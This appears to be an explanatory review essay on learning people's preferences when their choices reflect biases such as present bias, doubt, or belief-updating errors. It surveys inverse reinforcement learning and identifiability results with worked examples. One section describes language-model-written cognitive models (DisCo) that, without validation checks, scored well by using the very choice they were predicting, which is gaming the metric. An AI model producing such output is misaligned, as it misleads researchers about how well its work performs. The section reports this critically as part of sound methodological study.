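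*Differentiable Causal Discovery for Singular Linear Models under Confounding* (2026) uses BIC and WBIC to compare two diagrams of which variables cause which. At a singular setting, the two diagrams explain the data about equally well. BIC favours the one with fewer links, while WBIC leaves them almost tied. For a learner deciding whether someone discounts the future, a tie would mean keeping both possibilities open instead of ruling out the bias because the penalty for adding it was too large.

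Minimum description length has the same problem if the learner uses the approximate formula for C, which assumes that the best estimates lie well inside the allowed ranges. An estimate of k at or near zero violates that assumption. The exact sum over all possible records doesn't need it, but can be computed only in small experiments.

### Models written by a language model

Automated searches can try many more models than a researcher would write by hand. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) describes DisCo, a system in which a language model writes candidate models of human behaviour as short programs. Each run generates 200 candidates, keeps those with low BIC and prompts the language model to improve on them. DisCo fits each candidate to the first half of a person's trials and calculates BIC on the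 second half. This is stricter than ordinary BIC because it penalises parameters even though they weren't fitted to the trials being scored. A final test uses people whose data weren't used in the search.

DisCo also checks the programs themselves. A "Validator" rejects programs that break the rules of the task, for example by using the choice they are supposed to predict. A "Cleaner" identifies parameters that are highly correlated with others or hardly vary between people, and prompts the language model to remove or merge them.

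Kwon and colleagues tested these checks on a planning task. When they started from a simple learning model and used both checks, the average BIC was 221 over five runs. Without either check, the average fell to 158, an apparently large improvement, but the runs varied widely. Nearly 18% of the accepted candidates gave different predictions when run twice on the same input, and 2.5% used the choice they were predicting. Kwon and colleagues suspect that such violations explain some of the low scores. Testing on new people can't catch a program that uses the choice it is predicting, because the program can use their choices too.

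Models with lower BIC also didn't reliably have parameters with a clear meaning. In three representative runs with the Validator, BIC was between 216 and 225, and people with higher IQ scores planned ahead more and chose more consistently, as in earlier research. In a run without the Validator, BIC was 173, but IQ was not linked to planning, and people with higher IQ scores appeared to choose less consistently. Correlations with IQ are only indirect evidence that a parameter measures what its name suggests, but a parameter whose relation to IQ reverses between models can't have the same meaning in both.

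In a different task, people had to learn which of three options was most rewarding, and the best option changed every 15 trials. The standard model has separate learning rates for good and bad surprises, and had a BIC of 76.1. Models that DisCo developed from a minimal starting point averaged 70.6. Kwon and colleagues describe a discovered model with a single learning rate, in which the values of unchosen options fade over time. In this model, differences between people come from forgetting instead of unequal learning from good and bad results. People's choices after the best option changes could distinguish the two explanations. If people forget, they should be slower to switch to the new best option the longer they have gone without choosing it.

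## What observations can separate one bias from another?

An observation helps to separate two biases only if they lead to different predictions about it, and it helps more the further apart those predictions are. The test that could separate forgetting from unequal learning relies on this principle.

The table gives four explanations of why someone smokes every morning and the further behaviour each predicts. "Tempted" here means that the person wants to quit but discounts hyperbolically.

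| Explanation | Smokes this morning | Orders cigarettes today for tomorrow | Would pay to have none in the house next week | Expects to smoke next week | Smokes less after learning the true risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes smoking more than health | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Tempted, naive | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Tempted, sophisticated | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Underestimates the harm | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

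All four people have the same entry in the first column. No single column distinguishes all four, but any two people differ in at least one column.

Real behaviour is noisier than this. Suppose someone who likes smoking orders cigarettes for tomorrow 90% of the time, and someone who is tempted does so 10% of the time. Each order multiplies the odds in favour of liking by nine, so two orders turn even odds into 81 to 1. If the figures were 60% and 50%, it would typically take about 150 choices to reach 20 to 1.

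### The same person in different environments

In a single environment, behaviour doesn't fully determine the reward, even when the learner knows the choice rule. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows how much is left undetermined. With n situations and m actions in each, a reward consists of n × m numbers. The choice probabilities in each situation add up to one, so they provide only n × (m − 1) independent numbers. That leaves one unknown for each situation, which is how much the person values being there, including everything that follows. The learner therefore can't separate an action's immediate reward from the value of what it leads to.

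Observations from a second environment can separate one bias from another. Cao and colleagues prove that a learner can recover the reward, up to an added constant, if it observes behaviour driven by the same reward under two discount rates or in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences.

For example, suppose someone often drives along the coast to a café, and the log-odds of going rather than staying at home are 3. They could be going for the drive or for the café. The café then closes, and the same road now leads only to a car park that is worth nothing to them. If the log-odds fall to 1, the drive is worth 1 and the café was worth 2, measured in units of choice noise and ignoring discounting.

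In practice, this works only if the environments differ enough. If the café instead started closing unpredictably on one day in ten, the log-odds would fall by only 0.2, and any error in measuring that fall would be multiplied by ten in the estimate of the café's worth.

The proof assumes that the reward and the softmax choice rule stay the same across environments, and that the learner knows the noise level, the discount rates and the consequences of each action. It also assumes that the person plans correctly apart from the noise. Under these assumptions, a change of environment can separate immediate from future rewards, but false beliefs and changes in noise can mislead the learner. If the driver hasn't heard that the café has closed, the log-odds stay at 3 and the learner concludes that only the drive matters. If the driver cares only about the drive but chooses twice as noisily after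 the closure, the log-odds fall to 1.5 and the learner wrongly concludes that the café accounts for half the attraction.

To observe the same reward under two discount rates, a researcher would usually need two people who want the same things but differ in patience. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions for identifying a reward from two or three such agents, including a case where they share an environment and only their discount rates differ. Outside a simulation, it would be hard to know that two people want the same things before inferring what either wants.

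An approaching deadline can partly substitute for a second environment, because less of the future remains at each step. Cao and colleagues show that a deadline identifies the reward up to a constant if the reward is the same in every period, the learner knows the final payoff, and the available actions lead to sufficiently varied paths. Deadlines revealed less in Heidhues and Strack's model because the learner did not know how the payoffs varied from day to day.

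Variation between environments also helps to identify attitudes to risk. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, find that behaviour in one environment only partly identifies a person's utility function for risky outcomes, and that adding environments reduces the ambiguity. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 proof that, with enough variation between environments, an inferred reward can carry over to a new environment even if part of it remains unknown.

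In these results, the learner uses whatever environments it is given. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) instead lets the learner choose each environment after seeing how the agent behaved in the earlier ones. The agent's behaviour in a new environment can rule out some of the remaining rewards, so a learner that can choose may avoid environments that would rule out none.

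### Commitments and predictions

A commitment is a choice that restricts later choices. Offering one could distinguish the two naive gym-goers who behave identically although only one would benefit from exercising. Suppose each can book a free class for tomorrow that they can't cancel. With k = 1, the class is worth −16/2 + 30/3 = 2 to the person who would benefit and −1/2 to the other, so the first will usually book it and the second usually won't.

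Neither would pay extra for the rule against cancelling, but a sophisticated person might, so willingness to pay for a restriction is evidence of foresight. It is an imperfect measure, though, because Carrera and colleagues showed in 2022 that making people more aware of their bias can reduce their demand for commitment.

People's predictions of their own choices test their foresight more directly. We can infer a person's present-bias factor β from their choices and the β they think they have from their predictions. A fully naive person thinks their β is 1.

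Researchers used this in a three-day online experiment in 2021 and 2022. Participants chose how many typing jobs to do today or on a later day, at rates from 1 to 9 pence a job, and each extra job took more work than the last. They also predicted some of their later choices, with a small bonus for accuracy. All payments came on the third day, so the experiment varied the timing of effort and pay separately:

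| Choice | Weight on pay | Weight on effort |
|---|---|---|
| Work today, pay on a later day | β for money | 1 |
| Work on a later day, pay on a later day | β for money | β for effort |
| Work today, pay today | 1 | 1 |

The top two rows together identify β for effort, and the top and bottom rows together identify β for money. Earlier experiments always paid on a later day, so they had no choices like those in the bottom row. In those experiments, the gap between predicted and actual same-day work reflects how well people foresee their bias about money, while comparing same-day with later work measures their bias about effort. To combine the two measures, researchers had to assume that both biases were equal.

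On average, participants took on 4.17 more typing tasks (about 14%) when the work was for a later day, and their predictions implied an increase of 3.09. In the main model, the estimates for effort were 0.70 for actual β and 0.80 for perceived β. For money, both were 0.95. When the researchers forced effort and money to have the same β, the estimates were 0.71 for actual β and 0.74 for perceived β, which made people look more aware of their bias.

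The evidence for separate biases is fairly good, since allowing them improved the fit significantly (p < 0.01). The evidence about foresight is weaker because the perceived β of 0.80 did not differ significantly from either 0.70, which would mean full foresight, or 1, which would mean none. The analysis also covered only 80 of the 138 people who started. One exclusion rule removed those who most often chose less work for later days, and such choices are evidence against present bias.

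A person can also predict their own behaviour well without understanding its causes. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2025), in *Misinterpreting Yourself*, study someone who underestimates his own present bias and remembers what he did, but not exactly what made it attractive at the time. He explains his behaviour by changing his beliefs about something other than his present bias.

Their model covers cases like this invented one. The number of parties a student attends each month is

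(this month's appeal + usual appeal he believes in) / 2 − β × later cost

The true average appeal is 10 and the later cost is 8. His β is 0.5, but he thinks it is 0.75. At first he expects to attend 10 − 6 = 4 parties a month, but he attends 10 − 4 = 6. He concludes that parties are more fun than he thought, which leads him to attend even more. Eventually he comes to believe that the usual appeal is 14. He then attends (10 + 14)/2 − 4 = 8 parties a month, which matches his prediction of 14 − 6 = 8.

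Heidhues and colleagues call this "apparent sophistication". The student's predictions are perfect, but he attends more parties than a sophisticated student with the same preferences, who would attend six. A learner that treated his accurate predictions as proof of foresight would also overestimate how much he enjoys parties.

A change in incentives would distinguish him from a truly sophisticated student, who would predict his own response correctly. If the later cost rises to 12, he predicts 14 − 9 = 5 parties but attends 12 − 6 = 6. Heidhues and colleagues say that nobody has explicitly tested for apparent sophistication, but they argue that it fits data on experienced payday-loan borrowers, who mispredicted how they would respond to changed incentives.

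### Asking people what they believe

Asking the student about parties would reveal that he overrates them, but not that an unrecognised bias produced the belief. In many other cases, knowing what a person believes is enough to tell the competing explanations apart. In the delayed-payment example, asking a person how likely they think they are to be paid would separate doubt from discounting, even when both grow with delay in the same way.

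In 2004, the economist Charles Manski made the general case for measuring expectations. Many combinations of preferences and expectations lead to the same choices, and economists usually decide among the combinations by assuming that people's expectations are accurate. Surveys that ask people for probabilities can test or replace that assumption, but only if people report the beliefs they act on.

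Stated beliefs can also reveal biases in how people learn, especially if people report how uncertain they are. In *Belief Bias Identification*, Gonzalez-Fernandez (2026) asked 88 participants to estimate the share of red balls in each of 30 urns. For each urn, participants saw one to three balls and reported a belief, then saw three to seven more and reported again. They used one slider to set the share they expected and another to set their uncertainty.

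Together the sliders selected a beta distribution, which is a curve over the possible shares. Two numbers, a and b, determine the curve's shape. Under Bayes' rule, each red ball adds one to a and each blue ball adds one to b. An example shows why the uncertainty matters. Three people start with a = b = 3 and then see four red balls and one blue.

| How the person updates | a | b | Expected share of red | Standard deviation |
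|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 7 | 4 | 64% | 14 points |
| Counts each new ball twice | 11 | 5 | 69% | 11 points |
| Gives the earlier evidence a quarter of its weight | 5.5 | 2.5 | 69% | 15 points |

The two biased people report the same expected share but differ in their uncertainty, so a measure of uncertainty is needed to distinguish overreaction to new evidence ("overinference") from neglect of earlier evidence ("base-rate neglect"). To test for optimism, Gonzalez-Fernandez also paid participants for each red ball in half of the urns, which gave them a reason to hope for red.

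About 65% of participants showed the hot-hand fallacy, the most common bias, reading too much into the new balls when the last three were the same colour. Leaving this bias out of the model often made people appear to overreact in general, which is called overinference. When Gonzalez-Fernandez added streak effects to models that lacked them, 75 of 143 findings of overinference disappeared. Across additions of any kind, findings of the hot-hand fallacy disappeared only 7.2% of the time, and findings of base-rate neglect 1.9%.

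Only one participant had no detected bias under the full model, compared with 15 under the simplest model. Some of this drop may come simply from testing for more biases, but the hot-hand fallacy remained the most common bias after a correction for this.

The group-level estimates are much less reliable. In the simplest model, each red ball added about 37 to a, where Bayes' rule would add one, and the model explained less than 1% of the variation in reports. A few nearly certain answers may be responsible, since an expected share of 50% with an uncertainty of one percentage point makes a and b about 1,250 each. Measuring whole distributions provides more information but makes the results sensitive to how carefully people set the uncertainty slider.

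### Comparing short sequences of actions

If a learner only wants to know someone's goals, it may be able to cancel out the effect of their beliefs without measuring them. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, consider people who see two short sequences of a robot's actions and choose the one they prefer. In their model,

log-odds of choosing A = (reward during A + V at the end of A) − (reward during B + V at the end of B)

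V is the person's estimate of how well things will go after a sequence ends, and it can be wrong. If both sequences end in the same situation, the two V terms cancel and the choice depends only on the rewards along the way. Choices between sequences with different endings then reveal V.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that a reward and a V that fit all such preferences give the person's true goals, even if the person misunderstands the environment. The proof requires that a reward can represent the person's long-run preferences and that the person imagines a future in which the effects of each sequence eventually fade.

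A simulation included two people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One knew the walls were solid, while the other thought the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The two made different choices, but the learner recovered the same goal from both. When the paired three-step sequences always ended in different places, the learner needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reach a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using pairs with the same ending made learning faster, especially when the V terms were large.

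The simulated people chose exactly as the fitted model assumes, so the simulation doesn't test whether real people judge sequences this way. The method also can't identify why a person assigns a low V to a good situation, which could come from a false belief about what follows or from heavy discounting of it. If a person discounts later steps within a sequence, some of that bias will end up in the inferred reward, because the model gives every step the same weight.

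### Choosing the next question

Adaptive experimental design automates the search for informative questions. After each answer, the learner updates its probabilities and calculates how much each possible next question would reduce its uncertainty on average, which is called the expected information gain. It then selects the question with the largest gain. In the smoking example, if liking and temptation are equally likely and give predictions of 90% and 10%, asking about an order for tomorrow would remove 53% of the uncertainty, while observing another ordinary morning would remove none.

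Adaptive questions can lead to worse predictions than random ones when the learner's list of explanations omits the true one. Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, simulated people choosing whether to accept gambles with one possible gain and one possible loss. The learner fitted expected utility theory to 100 choices from a set of 200 gambles and predicted responses to the whole set. Adaptive questions produced accurate predictions sooner than random ones when the simulated people followed expected utility, but produced worse predictions when they followed prospect theory, which the learner's model didn't include.

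For a simpler example, suppose the true response to a question x between 0 and 1 is x², but the learner assumes a straight line. The most efficient way to estimate a line is to ask only at x = 0 and x = 1, where the responses are 0 and 1. The learner then fits the line y = x, whose average squared error over the whole range is six times that of the best line. The learner can't detect the error from these responses, because the line fits them exactly.

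Sloman and colleagues found that the harm generally grew with the gap between the learner's model and the truth. The harm was smaller when the learner assumed noisier choices, but the learner then learned less from each answer. They also suggest testing whether the model is wrong and including some exploratory questions.

Their simulations estimated the parameters of a single wrong model. A learner that chooses between several models could have a similar problem. Suppose its only models are liking and naive temptation, but the smoker actually underestimates the harm. The smoker orders cigarettes for tomorrow, so the learner assigns a high probability to the smoker liking smoking more than health. Telling the smoker the true risk would reveal the mistake, but an adaptive learner would assign no value to this test because both models predict no response.

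### What ordinary behaviour provides

A system that only observes behaviour can still use natural changes in people's circumstances, such as shop closures, price changes and approaching deadlines. These changes are most useful when they are unrelated to the person's preferences. If a smoker moves in with friends who don't allow cigarettes and then smokes less, the house rule might be the reason, but the smoker might also have moved there in order to quit. The assumption that the smoker's preferences were the same before and after the move would then be doubtful.

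Some commitments and predictions can also be observed, as when people lock money in savings accounts, book classes or set alarms. But people may choose a locked account because it pays more interest, and they may set an alarm for when they hope to get up rather than when they expect to. The three-day experiment avoided such ambiguities by controlling when people worked and were paid, but it still couldn't determine how well they foresaw their bias.

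Beliefs are harder to observe, since what someone does about a risk also depends on how much they care about it. People rarely compare short sequences unless asked, and adaptive design requires control over the questions. A passive observer therefore can't make most of the observations that best separate biases.

A system that asks questions may change the behaviour it is trying to explain. The researchers in the three-day experiment kept the bonus for accurate predictions small for this reason. With a large bonus, a sophisticated participant could have predicted that they would do a lot of work, to give their later self a reason to do it.

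## How many biases should a system that learns preferences include?

A system that learns mostly by watching people still has to decide which biases to model, using the choices it has observed. The simplest policy is to treat every error as noise and estimate only how much noise there is. The system could also add one well-supported bias, or include a long list with priors that hold each bias near zero unless the data support a larger effect. It could average over several lists, or train a neural network to learn how people plan without naming any biases.

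A good policy gets close to what the person really wants. Researchers can check this only when they know the person's preferences, so nearly all the evidence comes from simulated people.

### Better predictions with worse preferences

Shah and colleagues tried the neural network approach in 2019. They simulated agents moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. From 8,000 demonstrations, the network had to learn how the agents planned and what their rewards were. The researchers scored an inferred reward by planning optimally with it and measuring how much of the available true reward the plan earned. They also moved the walls and tested how well each learner predicted the agent's actions in the new grid. The table gives three results for an agent that plans optimally.

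| Learner | True reward earned | Actions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner, no biases | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Network that starts as an optimal planner, then learns planning and rewards together | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Network that learns planning and rewards together from scratch | 2.6% | 72.4% |

Choosing between these learners by how well they predicted would have meant picking the one that learned almost nothing about the reward. When a network learns from scratch, its "reward" can stand for something the agent avoids instead of something it seeks. Starting the network as an optimal planner adds the assumption that the agent seeks reward.

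A softmax model can fail in a similar way. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) reports this for extremely short-sighted simulated people. The model could reproduce their behaviour almost exactly but recovered their rewards less well than a model with the right bias. Many different rewards explained the behaviour about equally well.

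Across twelve kinds of simulated agent, half of them with noisy choices, the learned planner earned 89.5% of the available reward when the researchers gave it the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations. It earned 86.4% when it had no known rewards but started as an optimal planner. Networks that assumed softmax choices earned 79.7%, and networks that assumed optimal choices earned 67.0%. But using a network instead of exact planning lowered the reward for the optimal agent by about 11 percentage points, roughly the average gain from learning the bias. The method also assumes that people plan the same way across similar tasks, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption.

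Their results also suggest that modelling the noise correctly can matter more than including a bias. The exact planner earned 96.1% of the reward when it learned from naive hyperbolic discounters whose choices had no noise, even though it didn't model their discounting. It earned 8.7% when it learned from an unbiased agent with noisy choices. But this score can understate the harm of omitting a bias, because a learner can do well by finding the best square in the grid even if it misjudges all the others.

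### When noise stands in for a bias

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) measured what a learner loses by treating a biased person as merely noisy. It simulated eight kinds of imperfect planner, including short-sighted, over-optimistic, loss-averse and hyperbolically discounting ones. Each simulated person took up to 30 steps through a small random environment, and the learner tried to work out which of 64 reward functions the person had.

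The learner's score was the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward, so lower is better. A learner that considered all 64 possible rewards equally likely would score log 64, or 4.16. One that became confident in a wrong reward and gave the true one a probability of 0.001 would score 6.9. Learners that assumed softmax noise did so badly with biased people that ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior could be better.

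Learners that knew the bias did much better, and sometimes better than they did with perfectly rational people. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a far-sighted driver merged in much the same way whatever they wanted, so the learner gained only 0.004 of a possible 1.39 units of information. A short-sighted driver who cared a lot about speed would leave the road to overtake, while one who cared less would merge. The learner gained 0.696 units from watching the most short-sighted driver.

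A learner can rarely know exactly how strong someone's bias is. Chan and colleagues found that assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength was still better than assuming softmax in many cases. The learner also beat softmax when it confused two forms of short-sightedness, one with a steep discount rate and one with a fixed planning horizon. This is good evidence for including one well-supported bias, at least when the person has no others.

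Part of the harm may have come from the noise level, which Chan and colleagues fixed at α = 10 in their main comparison. Ghosal and colleagues instead fitted α for each person. Each simulated person first gave five responses while pursuing each of four known rewards. The learner estimated α from these responses, then inferred an unknown reward from five more. They compared this method with a default of α = 1 and with an "oracle" that was given the true model.

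When the people were unbiased but noisy, the fitted model did about as well as the oracle. For biased people, it improved on the default if they were short-sighted or cared mainly about the best moment of an experience, but not if they were over-optimistic or over-pessimistic. The fitted model often still did much worse than the oracle.

Ghosal and colleagues also found that assuming too little noise does more harm than assuming too much. Suppose someone prefers one option to another by one unit of utility but picks the worse one. If the learner compares the true preference with its exact opposite, this choice favours the opposite by e^α to 1, where a higher α means the learner assumes less noise. The odds are 2.7 to 1 at α = 1 and 148 to 1 at α = 5.

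If the person makes the same mistake every day, assuming more noise only delays the error. The odds against the true preference reach 20 to 1 after three mistakes at α = 1, and after thirty at α = 0.1. Fitting α on tasks with known rewards gives some protection, because consistent mistakes would push the estimate towards zero. The learner would then learn almost nothing from the person's choices, which is better than learning the opposite of the truth but much worse than recognising the bias.

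Ghosal and colleagues repeated the comparison with seven people, asking them to pursue five given rewards. Fitting the noise helped when people demonstrated what to do using a deliberately awkward control interface, but it made little difference when they compared two routes, which they found easy. The sample was very small, and the researchers had assigned the goals.

### How accurate does the model have to be?

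No list of biases will describe a person perfectly. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore considers how much error a model can contain and still support accurate inferences about rewards. The theoretical results seem to conflict, largely because some cover the worst case and others cover better-behaved cases.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one result of each kind. When actions can vary continuously, a person's behaviour can be as close as we like to the learner's model and still lead to a very large error in the reward. Their proof changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that the learner happens to observe, which is unlikely to occur naturally. They also prove that under a smoothness condition

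average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person's behaviour and the model

The constant c is larger when action probabilities depend more sharply on the reward. If very different rewards lead to similar behaviour, c is small and the bound guarantees little, even for a fairly accurate model.

They also tested this with ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to crash because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a network to imitate their play, then moved the learner's model in stages from near-optimal play towards the imitation. The error in the inferred position of the landing pad fell as the model became more accurate. But this reward consists of a single number, and Hong and colleagues assume throughout that the data would identify the reward if the model were right.

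Skalse and Abate (2023) show in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, with unlimited data, the standard softmax model infers a reward with the correct optimal plan whenever the person's most frequent action in each situation is the best one, even if the noise in their choices doesn't follow the softmax rule. This condition fails when someone usually makes the wrong choice, such as a smoker who wants to quit but keeps smoking. The result also requires the learner to know the person's discount rate and how actions affect the environment.

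A slightly wrong discount rate can cause a large error in the learned reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all plans in the same order. They prove that if the learner's discount rate is wrong by any amount, the distance between the true and learned rewards cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the two rewards after standardising them.

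For example, suppose someone values money next year at 95% of the same amount today. They can have either a prize today or 100 next year, and they find the prize worse by one unit. The prize is therefore worth 94 to them. A learner that assumes 97% instead of 95% will infer that it is worth 96. This two-unit error is enough to make the learner wrongly choose the prize for this person over 95 in cash today.

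Small errors matter here because the person's choice depends on a difference of one unit between two much larger values. The theorem covers every possible reward, including ones where the difference is tiny compared with the values. Skalse and Abate (2023) note that such results may not hold if the learner can restrict the possible rewards in advance. They also criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the distance between reward parameters, since rewards that are close by this measure can rank plans in opposite orders.

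These results show that an approximately correct model isn't enough for a learner to be sure of its inferences, but they don't establish how large the error would be for a typical person. According to *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), some wrong assumptions about which options a person had do much more harm than others, so a system could lean towards the safer ones. Assuming a little too much noise is also a safer kind of error.

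### How many biases have these learners inferred at once?

More recent work models biases in greater detail but usually makes the problem easier by fixing the preferences. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (NeurIPS 2025) infers how simulated drivers' attention is biased towards some objects over others, using traffic scenes from a public Waymo data set. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (AAAI 2026) estimate an agent's memory limit and the false beliefs it produces.

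| Study | Biases inferred | Preferences | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | whatever the network learns | inferred | simulated agents |
| Chan and colleagues | none, the learner assumes one | inferred | simulated agents |
| Ghosal and colleagues | none, the learner fits the noise | inferred | simulated agents and 7 people |
| Hong and colleagues | none, the learner assumes a model | inferred | simulated agents and 10 people |
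| *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* | biases in attention | given | simulated drivers |
| Zhu and colleagues | one memory limit | given | simulated agents |

None of these studies tested a learner that infers preferences together with several named biases. Evans and colleagues inferred discounting and false beliefs with preferences in 2016, but did not run a systematic recovery study. Abels and colleagues fitted several biases to language models in 2026, but judged the result by its predictions. The case for including a long list of biases therefore rests mostly on calculation.

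### Few biases or many?

Including fewer biases gives more precise estimates and fewer false findings. But a longer list avoids the errors that omitted biases cause, which can't be fixed with more data, and it should also show more accurately how uncertain the inferred preferences are.

The delayed-payment example shows when each argument is stronger. Suppose again that k = 0.1 and that the person answers once at five days and once at ten. The learner can ignore the person's doubt about being paid, estimate it freely, or estimate it with a shrinking prior, which pulls the estimate towards zero much as a hierarchical model pulls individual estimates towards the group average.

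The table gives the typical error in k under each policy. The prior on q, which measures doubt, has a width of 0.2, so a believed chance of about 0.8 is typical.

| Person's believed chance of payment | Ignore doubt | Shrink doubt | Estimate doubt freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.017 | 0.026 | 0.085 |
| 0.8 | 0.054 | 0.047 | 0.085 |
| 0.5 | 0.161 | 0.125 | 0.085 |

Estimating doubt freely does worst when the person fully trusts the promise, and ignoring doubt does worst when they think the promise has only a 0.5 chance of being kept. Shrinking the estimate toward the prior does best in the middle case and is never the worst of the three, but it does badly when the doubt is much larger than is likely under the prior.

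Including more biases works better when there is more data. With ten answers at each delay and a believed chance of 0.5, ignoring doubt still gives an error of about 0.16, while estimating it with shrinkage gives 0.044 and estimating it freely gives 0.027.

A shrinking prior can't help in this way when the data don't identify the bias. For example, the concert ticket is worth 8 today if it arrives in five days and 6 if it arrives in ten, but these choices fix only the product of its worth and the believed chance of delivery, at 12. With the same prior, restricted to chances of at most 1, the learner would put the ticket's worth at about 13.7, with a 95% chance that it is below 17.8. The choices and the limit on chances imply only that the ticket is worth at least 12, and where the learner's figures fall within that range depends only on the prior.

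Including many biases also doesn't guarantee that a system will report its uncertainty accurately. The most flexible learner in Shah and colleagues' study, a network that learned from scratch, produced a single reward that was almost useless. A flexible learner has to report the range of preferences that fit the choices, or its users won't see how uncertain its estimate is.

Which biases the learner includes matters more than how many. It should include a bias if other evidence suggests that the bias is common and fairly large in this setting, and if leaving it out would noticeably change the inferred preferences. If the learner can't estimate the bias well from the choices, it needs a prior with a defensible width. It can leave out a bias that affects behaviour but not the inferred preferences, even if including that bias would improve predictions.

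### Averaging over lists

A learner that is unsure which list is right can keep several and weight each by its probability:

P(preferences | choices) = sum over lists of P(list | choices) × P(preferences | list, choices)

Averaging over lists of biases carries uncertainty about the list over to the preferences, while choosing a single list would hide it. But the weights depend on how well each list explains the choices, so a model with the wrong preferences can still get a high weight if it predicts well. In Steinhardt and Evans's boring-job example, a learner that started with equal odds would give more than 99% of the weight to the model in which the person enjoys boring jobs.

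The weights also depend on how the learner divides up the possibilities. Suppose it considers one model in which the smoker likes smoking and three in which the smoker gives in to temptation, and gives all four the same prior probability. Temptation then starts with 75% of the probability only because the researcher wrote more versions of it. The researcher can avoid this by first dividing the probability between liking and temptation, then dividing each share among its versions.

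The average of several possible preferences can also differ from all of them. If the smoker is equally likely to strongly prefer smoking or strongly prefer quitting, the average preference is close to indifference. A system that acted on this average might treat its choice as unimportant, when a mistake would be serious either way. It should keep the possibilities separate and work out the consequences of each action under each one.

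### Reporting what holds under every list

A learner can fit each list of biases, discard those that explain the choices badly, and report the range of preferences that remains rather than an average. The table shows this range for the concert ticket, allowing believed chances of delivery from 2/3 to 1.

| List of biases | Fits both values exactly? | Inferred worth of the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | 6.9 |
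| Doubt | no | 6.9 to 10.4 |
| Discounting | yes | 12 |
| Discounting and doubt | yes | 12 to 18 |

Under both lists that fit, the ticket is worth at least 12 to this person, so the learner can report that they would rather have the ticket now than 10 in cash. It can't determine whether they would prefer it to 14, because that depends on how much they doubted the delivery. If the learner names the bias responsible for this uncertainty, the reader knows what further evidence would help.

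The result depends on how poor a fit the learner tolerates. If each value came from a single answer with an error of about 10%, the answers would be only about eight times less probable under the list with no biases than under a perfect fit. A cautious learner might keep that list, which would give a range of 6.9 to 18. Four such answers at each delay would raise the factor of eight to about 4,000, but they would not narrow the range of 12 to 18.

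A report like this should also state the limits on each bias, because a learner that allowed every conceivable bias couldn't draw any conclusions. The upper figure of 18 comes from assuming that the person put the chance of delivery at 2/3 or more. With a limit of 1/2, the upper figure would be 24, and with no limit, the ticket could be worth any amount above 12.

Lists that agree can also be wrong, because they may all leave out the same thing. People often enjoy looking forward to a concert, for example, which would raise the value of a ticket that arrives later. None of the four lists includes this, so the ticket itself could be worth less than 12.

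### Acting when the lists disagree

A difference between the lists matters only if it changes what the system should do. Suppose the system can buy the ticket for this person. Under either list that fits, it should buy at a price of 11 and not at 20. At 14 the lists lead to different choices, so more information would be useful.

The system can work out how much that information is worth. Suppose the ticket is equally likely to be worth 12 or 15. Buying it at 14 would lose 2 or gain 1, for an average loss of 0.5, so without more information the system shouldn't buy. If it first asked how likely the person had thought delivery was, it would learn the ticket's worth and buy only if that was 15. The average gain would be 0.5, so asking is worthwhile if the time and annoyance of answering matter less to the person than a gain of 0.5.

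When the system can't ask the person, it can look for an action that does reasonably well under every explanation, and prefer actions that the person can refuse or undo. It shouldn't hide the smoker's cigarettes, since that would wrong someone who simply likes smoking. It could offer to lock the cigarettes away until the next day. Someone who likes smoking can decline and lose little, and someone who knows he is tempted may accept. A naive smoker, who expects to resist without help, would probably decline too, so the offer limits the harm from the system's mistakes but probably wouldn't help him.
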